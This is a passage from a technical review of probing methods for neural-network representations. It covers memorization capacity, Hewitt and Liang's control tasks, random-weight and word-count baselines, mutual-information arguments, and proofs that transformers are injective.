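Up to N = d+1, the share is 1, so a linear probe can fit every possible labeling. At N = 2(d+1), the share is one half, because 2d+1 coin tosses are as likely to give at most d heads as at most d tails. A linear probe can therefore memorize about two random labels per weight. *Machine learning with neural networks*, a 2019 textbook, describes the share as approaching a step function in high dimensions. With 768 coordinates, the share falls from 99% at about 1,450 points to 1% at about 1,630.

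Curved boundaries raise the limit. A quadratic boundary is a hyperplane in a larger space that adds the squares and products of the coordinates to the original ones. For a vector of 768 numbers, that space has 296,064 dimensions, so the limit is about 592,000 random labels instead of 1,538.

A nonlinearity seems to matter less for reading out information that a model has stored than for memorizing labels. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) studies how many features a vector can hold if a linear probe has to be able to read each one. The number can grow exponentially with the vector's dimension, and giving the probe a nonlinear activation does not increase it significantly.

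### 968 mouse sequences

*Genomic benchmarks* (Grešová, Martinek and colleagues, 2023) includes a small task that involves distinguishing mouse enhancers from other mouse DNA. Its 1,210 sequences have a median length of 2,381 nucleotides. Half are enhancers, and the rest are random stretches of the mouse genome with matching lengths. Grešová and colleagues put "dummy" in the dataset's name and meant it for quick trials of new methods, but Datta and colleagues used it as one of their test tasks, with 968 sequences for training and 242 for testing.

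DNABERT-2 produces vectors of 768 numbers, so a two-class logistic regression has 769 weights, including the intercept. By Cover's formula, the share of labelings of the 968 sequences that it can fit equals the probability of at most 768 heads in 967 coin tosses. The expected number of heads is 483.5, with a standard deviation of about 15.5, so 768 is more than 18 standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than one labeling in 10⁷⁹ is impossible to fit. If a researcher replaced the enhancer labels with coin flips, some setting of the weights would almost certainly still classify all 968 sequences correctly.

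On this task, logistic regression, which Datta and colleagues rank as the weakest of their three probes, can already memorize practically any labeling of the training sequences. Their MLP can therefore fit almost no additional labelings, even though it has about 525,000 weights here, or more than 500 per training sequence.

The formula assumes general position. Real vectors are less scattered than random ones, and some of their coordinates nearly repeat others. Exact coincidences are rare, so the count probably still holds, but some of the boundaries it includes would need very large weights to exploit tiny differences between vectors.

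Reducing the number of coordinates sharply reduces the share of labelings a linear probe can separate. *DNABERT-S* (2024), which introduced a DNA model for telling species apart, reports nearly the same performance after averaging each group of three coordinates into one, which leaves 256. With 256 coordinates and 968 sequences, fewer than one labeling in 10⁴⁹ is separable. A researcher would have to test whether the enhancer signal would remain after this averaging. The smaller probe could also still memorize a good deal. A least-squares fit with 257 weights would get about 73% of coin-flip labels right on its own training set.

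### Fitting old labels and predicting new ones

A probe that has memorized 968 coin-flip labels will be right about half the time on the next 242. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) examines what a perfect fit implies about a new point. The point is ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the training classes put it in one class and others put it in the other. For random labels and the dimensions of the mouse task, practically every new point is ambiguous. With many coordinates, the ambiguous share falls to 10% only when there are about 11 times as many examples as coordinates, which for DNABERT-2 means about 8,400 sequences.

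So the training labels alone often don't determine what a linear probe will predict. The prediction also depends on which of the many possible boundaries training produces. Cover notes that the analysis leaves out two things that help in practice: real classes tend to cluster, and some algorithms place the boundary midway between the classes.

*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) examines when logistic regression has no best setting of its weights. This happens when a hyperplane separates the classes. Doubling the weights that define the hyperplane then always makes the training labels more probable, so the weights can grow without limit. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the vectors, separation occurs once the number of coordinates exceeds half the number of examples, in line with Cover's count. Unbalanced labels are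 easier to separate. When 90% of the examples belong to one class, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.255 coordinates per example, so a probe with 768 coordinates can separate random labels for up to about 3,000 examples. These thresholds assume normally distributed coordinates.

A real relationship between vectors and labels also makes the classes easier to separate. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) shows that a strong relationship can make them separable even when examples far outnumber coordinates. A perfect training score may therefore come from memorization or from highly informative vectors, and only testing the probe on new data can show which.

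On the mouse task, the best frozen DNABERT-2 probe classified 184 of the 242 test sequences correctly (76.03%). Guessing would get about 121 right, with a standard deviation of 8, so the score is far too high to be luck, even if choosing the best probe inflated it a little. Memorizing the training labels can't explain it either, unless the test set contains close relatives of the training sequences.

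The probe could still have learned much of the task from the labels. Grešová and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the same task from the letters alone, without pretraining, and it reached 69.0%. That is 19 points better than guessing, compared with 26 for the DNABERT-2 probe. The 7-point difference is less than two standard errors, if the two sets of errors are independent. The baseline isn't very stable, though, since a second implementation of the same network scored only 50.0%. The probe's score shows that the vectors are useful for finding enhancers, but it is weak evidence that pretraining taught DNABERT-2 much about enhancers.

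### What regularization restricts

Researchers have several ways to hold a probe back, and they restrict different things.

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. Every boundary remains possible, because dividing all the weights by ten doesn't move the boundary. But confident predictions that depend on small differences incur a large penalty. If two classes lie 2 units apart along some direction, a weight of 3 separates their scores by 6. If they lie only 0.01 apart, the same separation takes a weight of 600, and the penalty is 40,000 times higher. Fitting random labels usually requires separating points that differ only slightly, so weight decay suppresses memorization more than it suppresses a clear signal. Cover's count doesn't reflect this effect because it doesn't depend on the distance between classes.

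A rank limit restricts how many weighted sums of the coordinates can influence the output. Hewitt and Liang factor the table of weights as A = LR, where R computes ℓ weighted sums and L turns them into class scores. The width of an MLP's hidden layer has the same role, and in their experiments a narrow layer limited memorization more reliably than dropout, which switches off random inputs and units during training. On a two-class task, a rank limit has no effect on a linear probe, which needs only one weighted sum. The weighted sums are still learned from the labels, unlike the fixed averaging in *DNABERT-S*.

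Early stopping limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. Training usually fits strong, consistent patterns before exceptions, so a short run tends to favor those patterns. How short the run must be depends on the step size and the scale of the coordinates. Hewitt and Liang tried limits from 100,000 update steps down to 1,500. Without weight decay, logistic regression on separable classes has no finite solution, so the result depends partly on the stopping rule, which researchers should report.

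Using fewer examples makes the training labels easier to fit, since Cover's share rises as N falls, but it also gives the probe less data to learn the task from. Hewitt and Liang cut their training data from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of individual cases. A probe that still does well with 400 sentences has had little opportunity to learn such a list.

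### Why a small gap does not mean a simple probe

A common check on a probe is to compare its training and test scores. A probe with close scores has not overfitted, but it is not necessarily simple. Hewitt and Liang warn that reducing the gap between the scores is not enough to stop a probe from memorizing.

One reason is that the gap between training and test scores depends on the amount of data. With enough examples, even an MLP with a million weights can score about the same on both, although it can express just as many rules as it could with fewer examples.

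Another reason is that the same items often occur in both the training and test sets. Suppose a layer's vectors reveal which word they belong to, and the probe learns a table that lists "dog" as a noun and "quickly" as an adverb. Most words in a test text also appear in a large training text, so the table works almost as well there. The gap between training and test scores is small and the test score is high, but the parts of speech came from the probe, much as the knowledge of English did in Adi and colleagues' word-order task.

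Researchers can prevent this by splitting the data differently. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used an MLP with one hidden layer of 200 units to predict properties such as the tense of a sentence's main verb. They put each word that carries the answer in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so memorizing verbs would not have helped. This kind of split still can't detect a probe that has learned a general rule from the labels, such as that English verbs ending in "-ed" are usually in the past tense. If the probe can recover the spelling from the vectors, the rule also works on new verbs, and the gap stays small.

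## Can control experiments separate the representation from the probe?

Hewitt and Liang's control task replaces the labels to measure how well a given probe can memorize a label for each word from a given set of vectors. Two other common controls replace the vectors instead, using either those of an untrained network or simple word counts.

### Random tags that stay fixed

Hewitt and Liang start with a real task in which a probe assigns one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. They draw one tag at random for every word in the vocabulary, using the real frequencies of the tags, and then relabel the whole corpus. If "dog" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the training and test texts gets that tag, whatever the sentence. They then train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the new labels.

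No pretrained model can have learned these tags, because they have nothing to do with English. A probe can still learn them if it can tell from a vector which word the vector belongs to and can store that word's tag. For words that never occurred in training it can only guess. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, work out the best possible score:

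best control accuracy = 1 − u(1 − c)

Here u is the share of test tokens whose word is new, and c is the share of those tokens that carry the most common tag. If u is 3% and c is 13%, a perfect memorizer scores 97.4%.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a 2018 text model with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors that don't depend on context. The results below are for the first recurrent layer, with probes trained on the Penn Treebank, a set of news texts annotated by hand for grammar.

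| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| The same MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP predicted real tags almost equally well, but the MLP was far better at predicting random ones. Even the linear probe memorized a lot, probably because a fairly small number of common words make up most of any text. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity but raised the linear probe's to 29.8.

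A second task shows that the same selectivity score, including zero, can mean different things on different tasks. The probe has to find each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on in the sentence. In the control version, each word type is randomly assigned to attach always to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The one-hidden-layer MLP scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single table of weights, had a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's prose gives 16.7, but its table lists that value for the bilinear probe with dropout.) The control is easier here than finding heads, which lowers selectivity.

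### Two layers change places

Several earlier studies had found that probes recover parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang also compared these layers by selectivity, and added to the comparison an untrained recurrent network that takes ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Vectors | Linear, real tags | Linear, selectivity | MLP, real tags | MLP, selectivity |
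|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer than on the second, but selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and use its identity to look up its usual tag. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy would be weak evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

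The paper describes the second layer as more selective for every probe on both tasks, but it reports that the bilinear probe's selectivity for grammatical heads is 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. The accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, is more cautious about the layers, saying that the result fits the word-lookup explanation but only reopens the question.

### Untrained networks

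With an MLP probe, the untrained network in the table scores 97.1, slightly above the 97.0 for ELMo's second layer. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) had already reported such results and gave the random-weight baseline much of its importance. To run this baseline, researchers build the same architecture, leave its weights at their random starting values, and train the same probe on its vectors.

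Zhang and Bowman probed recurrent networks with an MLP of 1,000 hidden units. When trained on all of the roughly 50,000 labeled sentences, the probe tagged 96.9% of words correctly from their largest bidirectional language model and 93.7% from the untrained network. A baseline that gave each word its most frequent tag, without using a network, was right 89.9% of the time, well below the result from the untrained network.

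An untrained recurrent network still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbors, in an arbitrary but consistent way. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe could identify the neighbors from this mixture and memorize which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they first trained the probe on only 1% of the labeled sentences, which leaves few combinations to memorize. The language model's score fell only to 94.8%, but the untrained network's fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% that the most-frequent-tag rule scored with the same data. They also trained probes to name a nearby word from a vector, and the untrained networks did better at this than every trained one.

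Given the second test, subtracting the untrained score from the trained score does not measure how much pretraining contributed. Pretraining makes grammatical information easier to extract and the exact neighboring words harder to extract, and a probe with plenty of labels can use either. When the two scores are close, the probe may be using different information from the trained and untrained vectors, and training it on fewer labels can reveal this.

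Reducing the number of labels does not always reveal a difference between pretrained and random weights. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* found that random weights often matched pretrained ones on brain recordings. Cutting the labels to 10% noticeably widened the gap between them in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and the pretrained model did better than the random one with fewer labels in only two of those five.

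Random networks also differ from each other. The largest difference that study found between two random versions of one model was 0.115, on a task where they scored 0.857 and 0.741. A comparison with a single untrained copy can easily mislead when differences are this large. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan of a dead fish that seemed to show a response to human emotions, proposes treating the baseline as a statistical test against randomized networks. With R random networks, a simple version is

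p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + R)

so a researcher needs at least 19 of them to reach p = 0.05. The same paper points out that there are several things to randomize. Resetting all the weights tests whether the architecture and the probe are enough, while resetting one block tests what that block contributes. The choice matters for Hewitt and Liang's comparison, because their "untrained" network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which already say a good deal about parts of speech.

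The untrained-network baseline sometimes overturns a study's conclusion. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed a network that builds drug-like molecules step by step. Linear probes recovered chemical properties well, but they did essentially as well on an untrained copy, with a difference of less than 0.005 on drug-likeness. The way the network takes in atoms and bonds made these properties easy to recover, so the probes had found nothing that the network learned.

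### Classifiers that see only the surface

A surface-feature baseline trains a classifier on simple features of the input instead of the network's representations. For text, the usual choice is TF-IDF, which counts the words or word pieces in each text and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. A classifier trained on these counts has no access to word order or context. If it scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond the text's vocabulary. For DNA models, researchers count short runs of letters instead.

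Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, used this baseline to test probes in seven languages. The task was to separate yes/no questions from questions that ask for content, such as who or when. They trained MLP probes on averaged vectors from each layer of Glot500-m, a text model that covers 511 languages, and compared them with two classifiers trained on word-piece counts, one linear and one tree-based (XGBoost).

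| Language | Linear, counts | XGBoost, counts | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 90.9 | 97.4 | 85.7 |
| English | 83.6 | 80.9 | 97.3 |
| Finnish | 84.5 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 65.5 | 80.9 |
| Japanese | 64.1 | 64.1 | 82.6 |
| Korean | 66.3 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 77.2 | 97.3 |

Arabic often marks a yes/no question with the particle *hal*, so a classifier can identify many of these questions by checking for one word. Averaging the token vectors may also have diluted that word's contribution to the probe's input. The Arabic test set has at most about 170 questions, which makes the linear classifier's lead over the probe uncertain, but XGBoost's lead of almost 12 points is too large to be chance. An English-only study would not have shown that a baseline can beat the probe. In Japanese, where yes/no and content questions can end in the same particle, the probe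 is far ahead of both baselines.

The properties that people want to detect in language models vary in the same way. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word counts alone detect both toxic text and jailbreak attempts with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98. For sentiment, word counts reached 0.83, while a classifier on the model's vectors reached 0.97. This gap makes sense because sentiment can depend on how words combine, as when "not bad" is used as praise.

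A surface baseline is an estimate with its own error. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions during pretraining, and subtracted a baseline to correct for surface differences between the sets of questions. When Braun re-estimated this correction on different splits of the data, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution used in the significance test. Including that variation raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

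### Shuffled labels are a different control

Many recent studies report a random-label control that, unlike Hewitt and Liang's, shuffles labels across examples, so two occurrences of the same word can get different labels. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the control task only as giving inputs random labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on thirteen language models scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on a three-class task and averaged 0.332 after shuffling.

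If each example has its own random label, nothing a probe memorizes in training helps it on new examples, so it will score at chance however many weights it has. This control can expose a faulty metric or a score that comes from uneven class sizes, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention probe predicted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to exam questions with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. *Reasoning Theater* concludes that the attention probe reads out information instead of computing the answer itself, because the same probe stayed at chance after training on random labels. This doesn't follow, since a probe that computed part of the answer would also stay at chance on random labels.

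*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that a probe sorting texts by ten emotions scored 63.6%, compared with 10.6% with shuffled labels and 54.6% for a classifier using word counts. The shuffled-label comparison alone would suggest that the model contributed 53 points, but the probe beat the word-count classifier, which had no access to the model, by only 9. Testing an untrained network can also reveal what shuffled labels miss. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows the Pythia text models through pretraining, probes for comparing numbers scored below 0.56 with shuffled labels but already scored 0.86 to 0.89 on the model before any training. The probes probably learned a value for each number from its token, since the same numbers occurred in the training and test sets.

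A proper control task gives each item a random label and repeats that label whenever the item recurs. For part-of-speech tagging, the item is the word. Belinkov notes that the choice is less clear for properties of whole sentences, since sentences hardly ever repeat. The item can also be a position, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes vectors from a model's written reasoning to predict which ones will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One of the study's controls therefore gives every vector at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUC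 of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone does not explain their performance.

Controls for proteins need a similar adjustment. There are only twenty standard amino acids, so if a control gives each one a random label, the probe has to memorize only twenty labels. Its performance is weak evidence of whether it could memorize thousands of local patterns.

### Is memorizing a fault?

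Pimentel and colleagues object to the control task itself. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence. The control task always gives it the same tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing those that are bad at lookup. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing words, since people who know a language have memorized a great many.

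Pimentel and colleagues also reject Hewitt and Liang's examples. The large MLP often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", for plural ones, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang guessed that the MLP was combining separate signs of plurals and of names in a way that the representation did not. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the MLP still makes fewer errors overall, so it gives a less misleading picture of what the vectors contain. They think a probe should estimate all the information in a representation, so any restriction on the probe makes the estimate worse.

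The objection that the control task does not resemble language is weak, because a test of memory can be artificial. The objection about memorizing is stronger. Assigning each word its most frequent tag is right for about 90% of words in Zhang and Bowman's data, so most real tagging is lookup too, and a probe that can't do it will miss tags that any tagger should get right. But a lookup table built from the probe's training labels is something the probe learned, whether or not human speakers have something similar. Whether that matters depends on whether the researcher wants to describe the language or the pretrained model.

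### What the control score depends on

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption that the control score therefore measures the probe alone. On GPT-2, they compared linear and MLP probes with a method that has no separate classifier. This method trains 200 vectors, places them before the input, and takes the answer from GPT-2's next-token prediction. They repeated the experiments on a GPT-2 with random weights.

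| Method | Real tags, pretrained | Random tags, pretrained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

All three methods were much worse at random tags on the untrained model, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Prompting also ranks very differently under the two controls. It has the lowest selectivity on the pretrained model (19.80, against 40.81 for the linear probe), but it looks best by the random-weight baseline because on the untrained model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58.

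Li and colleagues favor the second ranking, but that comparison is unfair to the other probes. Prompting works by steering GPT-2's computation, and a network with random weights has no useful computation to steer. Prompting's failure on the untrained model therefore doesn't show that it would learn little by itself on a working model, and its 74.48% on random tags suggests that it can learn a lot. Li and colleagues also mention that noise in the untrained model may prevent learning.

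Hewitt and Liang's results already implied that control scores depend on the vectors, since their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on this. In their case, though, random tags were easier to predict from the untrained network than from ELMo's first layer. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives linear control scores of 75.7 and 71.2, respectively. Their result may differ from Li and colleagues' because Hewitt and Liang kept the word vectors, while Li and colleagues randomized them. The amount of training data also affects the scores. In *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021), selectivity rose in later layers and generally fell as the training data grew. A control score therefore measures how well a particular probe, trained on a particular amount of data, can use a particular set of vectors to find entries in a memorized table.

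### Are the two sides measuring the same thing?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They write the probe's average prediction loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tags T before seeing any vectors, and I(T; R) is the information that the vectors R carry about them. KL is the distance between the probe's predictions and the best possible predictions from those vectors. A low loss can come from informative vectors or from a probe that has learned the task well, so Hewitt and Liang's distinction holds up. Measured in loss instead of accuracy, selectivity becomes

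control loss − real loss = I(T; R) + KL(control) − KL(real) + constant

Pimentel and colleagues prefer a different criterion, the gain, which compares the loss on the real vectors with the loss on vectors stripped of context. The gain's error has the same form. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two criteria are equivalent up to irrelevant terms.

The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the vectors. This is true of shuffled labels but not of Hewitt and Liang's, because their labels depend on the word and the word can be identified from the vectors. If their labels were independent of the vectors, no probe could beat guessing on the control task, and the linear probe could not have reached 71.2. The KL(control) term reflects a probe's ability to memorize, but the derivation treats it as irrelevant because of this assumption.

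The experiments don't show that the two criteria are equivalent either. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by both. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call the agreement high because it is similar to the correlation between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion, but those correlations are only 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov's review repeats the conclusion that the criteria are almost equivalent, but correlations this low don't support it. By both criteria, a little weight decay helped, and on multilingual BERT, a masked-token text model, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than linear ones.

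### What selectivity can settle

A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorized its answers, so the large MLP's selectivity of 4.5 does not mean that ELMo contributed 4.5 points and the probe the rest. Selectivity is more useful for judging a small improvement. Moving from the linear probe to the large MLP adds 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so that gain on real tags is poor evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a nonlinear form. Selectivity also shows when a probe is larger than it needs to be, as with the MLP that kept its accuracy with 10 hidden units. Finding such settings takes a search, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) aims to avoid by measuring the probe's complexity directly.

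Selectivity doesn't settle whether to use an MLP or a bilinear probe to predict grammatical heads. With settings tuned for selectivity, the two-hidden-layer MLP scored 92.8 with a selectivity of 3.0, and the bilinear probe scored 91.0 with a selectivity of 7.9. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be the right choice for this task, since a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

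For comparing layers, a later method is better. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the probe the word's identity for free, so that a layer gets credit only for what it adds. They train one probe on the context-free word vector B joined to the layer's vector h, and another on B joined to zeros:

conditional score = performance on [B, h] − performance on [B, 0]

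In RoBERTa, the conditional scores show that the part-of-speech information already available from the word itself fades in the later layers, while the information the model adds from context persists much deeper. Ordinary comparisons, which don't separate the two, had suggested that part-of-speech information fades overall. In ELMo, conditional scoring reduces the first layer's lead over the second on fine-grained tags from 0.04 bits per word to 0.01, but the first layer stays ahead.

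## Why do some researchers argue for the most powerful probe?

Control tasks and untrained networks are meant to keep the probe's own learning out of the result. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that this learning does no harm. No probe, however large, can predict labels on new inputs from vectors that hold no information about them, so a good score always reflects something in the vectors. But a weak probe can miss information that is there and lead a researcher to report that the model lacks it. A researcher who wants to measure how much information the vectors hold should therefore use the probe that predicts best, whatever its size.

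By this standard, even the averaged word vectors in Adi and colleagues' experiment held information about word order.

### A lower bound on information

Let T be the label and R the vector. The entropy of T is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the vector, in bits:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. It applies the same formula to the true probabilities p(t | r) for each vector r, then averages over the vectors. Mutual information is the difference:

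I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows p(t | r). A probe supplies its own probabilities q(t | r), and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over pairs of vectors and their true labels. This is the loss that training usually minimizes. For a single pair, it splits into two parts:

−log₂ q(t | r) = −log₂ p(t | r) + log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

Over all pairs, the first part averages to H(T | R). The second averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the KL in Zhu and Rudzicz's formula. So

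cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL

KL can't be negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, the average of ln(q/p) for any vector is at most Σq − Σp = 1 − 1 = 0, and KL is minus that average, converted to bits. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(T | R), which gives

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

The difference between a probe's bound and the true value is exactly the KL divergence. A better probe has a smaller divergence, so its bound is closer to the true value, and a perfect probe's bound would equal it.

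Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. In their terms, learning the task means bringing the probe's predicted distribution, q, closer to the true distribution, p, which depends only on the vectors and the labels. On this view, simple probes are valid but less informative. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) shows that a linear probe's average loss also gives a lower-bound estimate of mutual information.

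### Two invented probes

Suppose helix, strand and neither are equally common among the residues of some proteins. The entropy of the label is then log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. A probe that always gives each class a probability of one third has a loss of 1.585 bits, so its bound is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear probe has a loss of 0.70 bits on new proteins and an MLP has a loss of 0.55. The linear probe gives a lower bound of 1.585 − 0.70 = 0.885 bits on the information the vectors hold about secondary structure, and the MLP gives a lower bound of 1.035 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the second is tighter. According to this argument, the extra 0.15 bits were already in the vectors, and the linear probe failed to extract them.

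For example, if the true probabilities given a residue's vector are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the remaining uncertainty is 0.92 bits, and no probe can have a lower expected loss. A probe that answers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an expected loss of 1.05 bits. The difference of 0.13 bits is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's for that vector.

### Why the loss has to come from new data

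The bound applies to the probe's expected loss on new examples, and the training loss can be far lower. On the 968 mouse sequences, a logistic regression on DNABERT-2's vectors could separate almost any set of labels assigned by coin flip. Its training loss could then approach zero, and the formula would return nearly 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common classes, even though the vectors hold no information about the coin flips. On new sequences, the overconfident probe would have a loss above 1 bit, so the formula would return a negative number. That is a correct lower bound but a useless one, because information is never negative.

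Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, analyze estimates computed on the same examples used to fit the probe. Their bound on the error grows with the complexity of the probe family, so estimates from training data are least reliable for the probes that Pimentel and colleagues recommend. Held-out data avoids this problem, but some random error remains. With 242 test sequences whose losses have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average loss has a standard error of about 0.06 bits, so an estimate can exceed the true information by chance.

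For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks with randomly chosen depths, widths and dropout rates, picked the one with the lowest validation loss, and used its loss on the test set. A network too large for its training data would overfit and not be picked. Their argument therefore supports using the probe with the lowest loss on new data, which may be small, even though their slogan is that bigger probes are better.

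### What the argument costs

Suppose a researcher finds the perfect probe and measures I(T; R) exactly. Let S be the input sequence. The data processing inequality gives I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If different sequences always produce different vectors, someone with enough computing power could work out S from R. The same inequality then gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), so the two quantities are equal.

The representation therefore holds exactly as much information about the label as the raw sequence does. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own definition, searching for syntax in a model's vectors is nonsensical because the answer is known in advance.

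This equality holds with or without pretraining. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective up to each layer. An untrained network therefore also keeps all the information in its input, so mutual information can't be used to show that a model has learned anything.

Mutual information is far from the ordinary meaning of information, as encryption shows. Suppose someone encrypts a protein's amino acid sequence with RSA, a standard cipher. With unlimited computation, anyone who has the public key could recover the sequence, so the encrypted version has the same mutual information with the secondary structure as the original. But any ordinary probe trained on the encrypted version would do no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues use RSA to make this point about text. Hewitt and colleagues give a more extreme example,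 in which giving every sentence its own arbitrary number preserves as much mutual information with any property as BERT's representation does.

Taken literally, the advice to use the best probe could lead researchers to measure the probe instead of the model. A sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the amino acid sequence from the model's vectors and run a good structure predictor on it. That probe would score well on any injective layer of any model, trained or not.

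If the mapping from sequences to vectors is injective, H(T | R) equals H(T | S), which is the same for every layer and every model. When a probe has a lower loss on layer 20 than on layer 5, the whole difference therefore comes from the KL term, which the derivation treats as the probe's error. In the invented example, if the sequence almost completely determines the secondary structure, nearly all of the MLP's 0.55 bits are error.

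### Do transformers really keep everything?

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two words in context ever receive the same vector. They reasoned that a match is infinitely unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. This argument is plausible but doesn't prove the assumption, since a network could map many inputs to one output.

In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for predicting the next token, are injective. With the activation functions that most current models use, the squared distance between the last-token vectors of two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero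 only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume in the space of weights.

To rule out the first possibility, the proof constructs one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token, that token's embedding is enough to separate them. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore produce a collision with probability zero. The proof then shows that a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weights but almost never flatten it, so training has probability zero of moving the weights onto the collision set. This holds for any finite number of steps and for all prompts up to a fixed length at once.

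Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by comparing the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found none in any layer of the models they tested. The smallest distance they list for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.001, in the first layer. That is a thousand times their collision threshold, and the distances grow in later layers. In a harder test on GPT-2 and Gemma 3, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. They again found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model.

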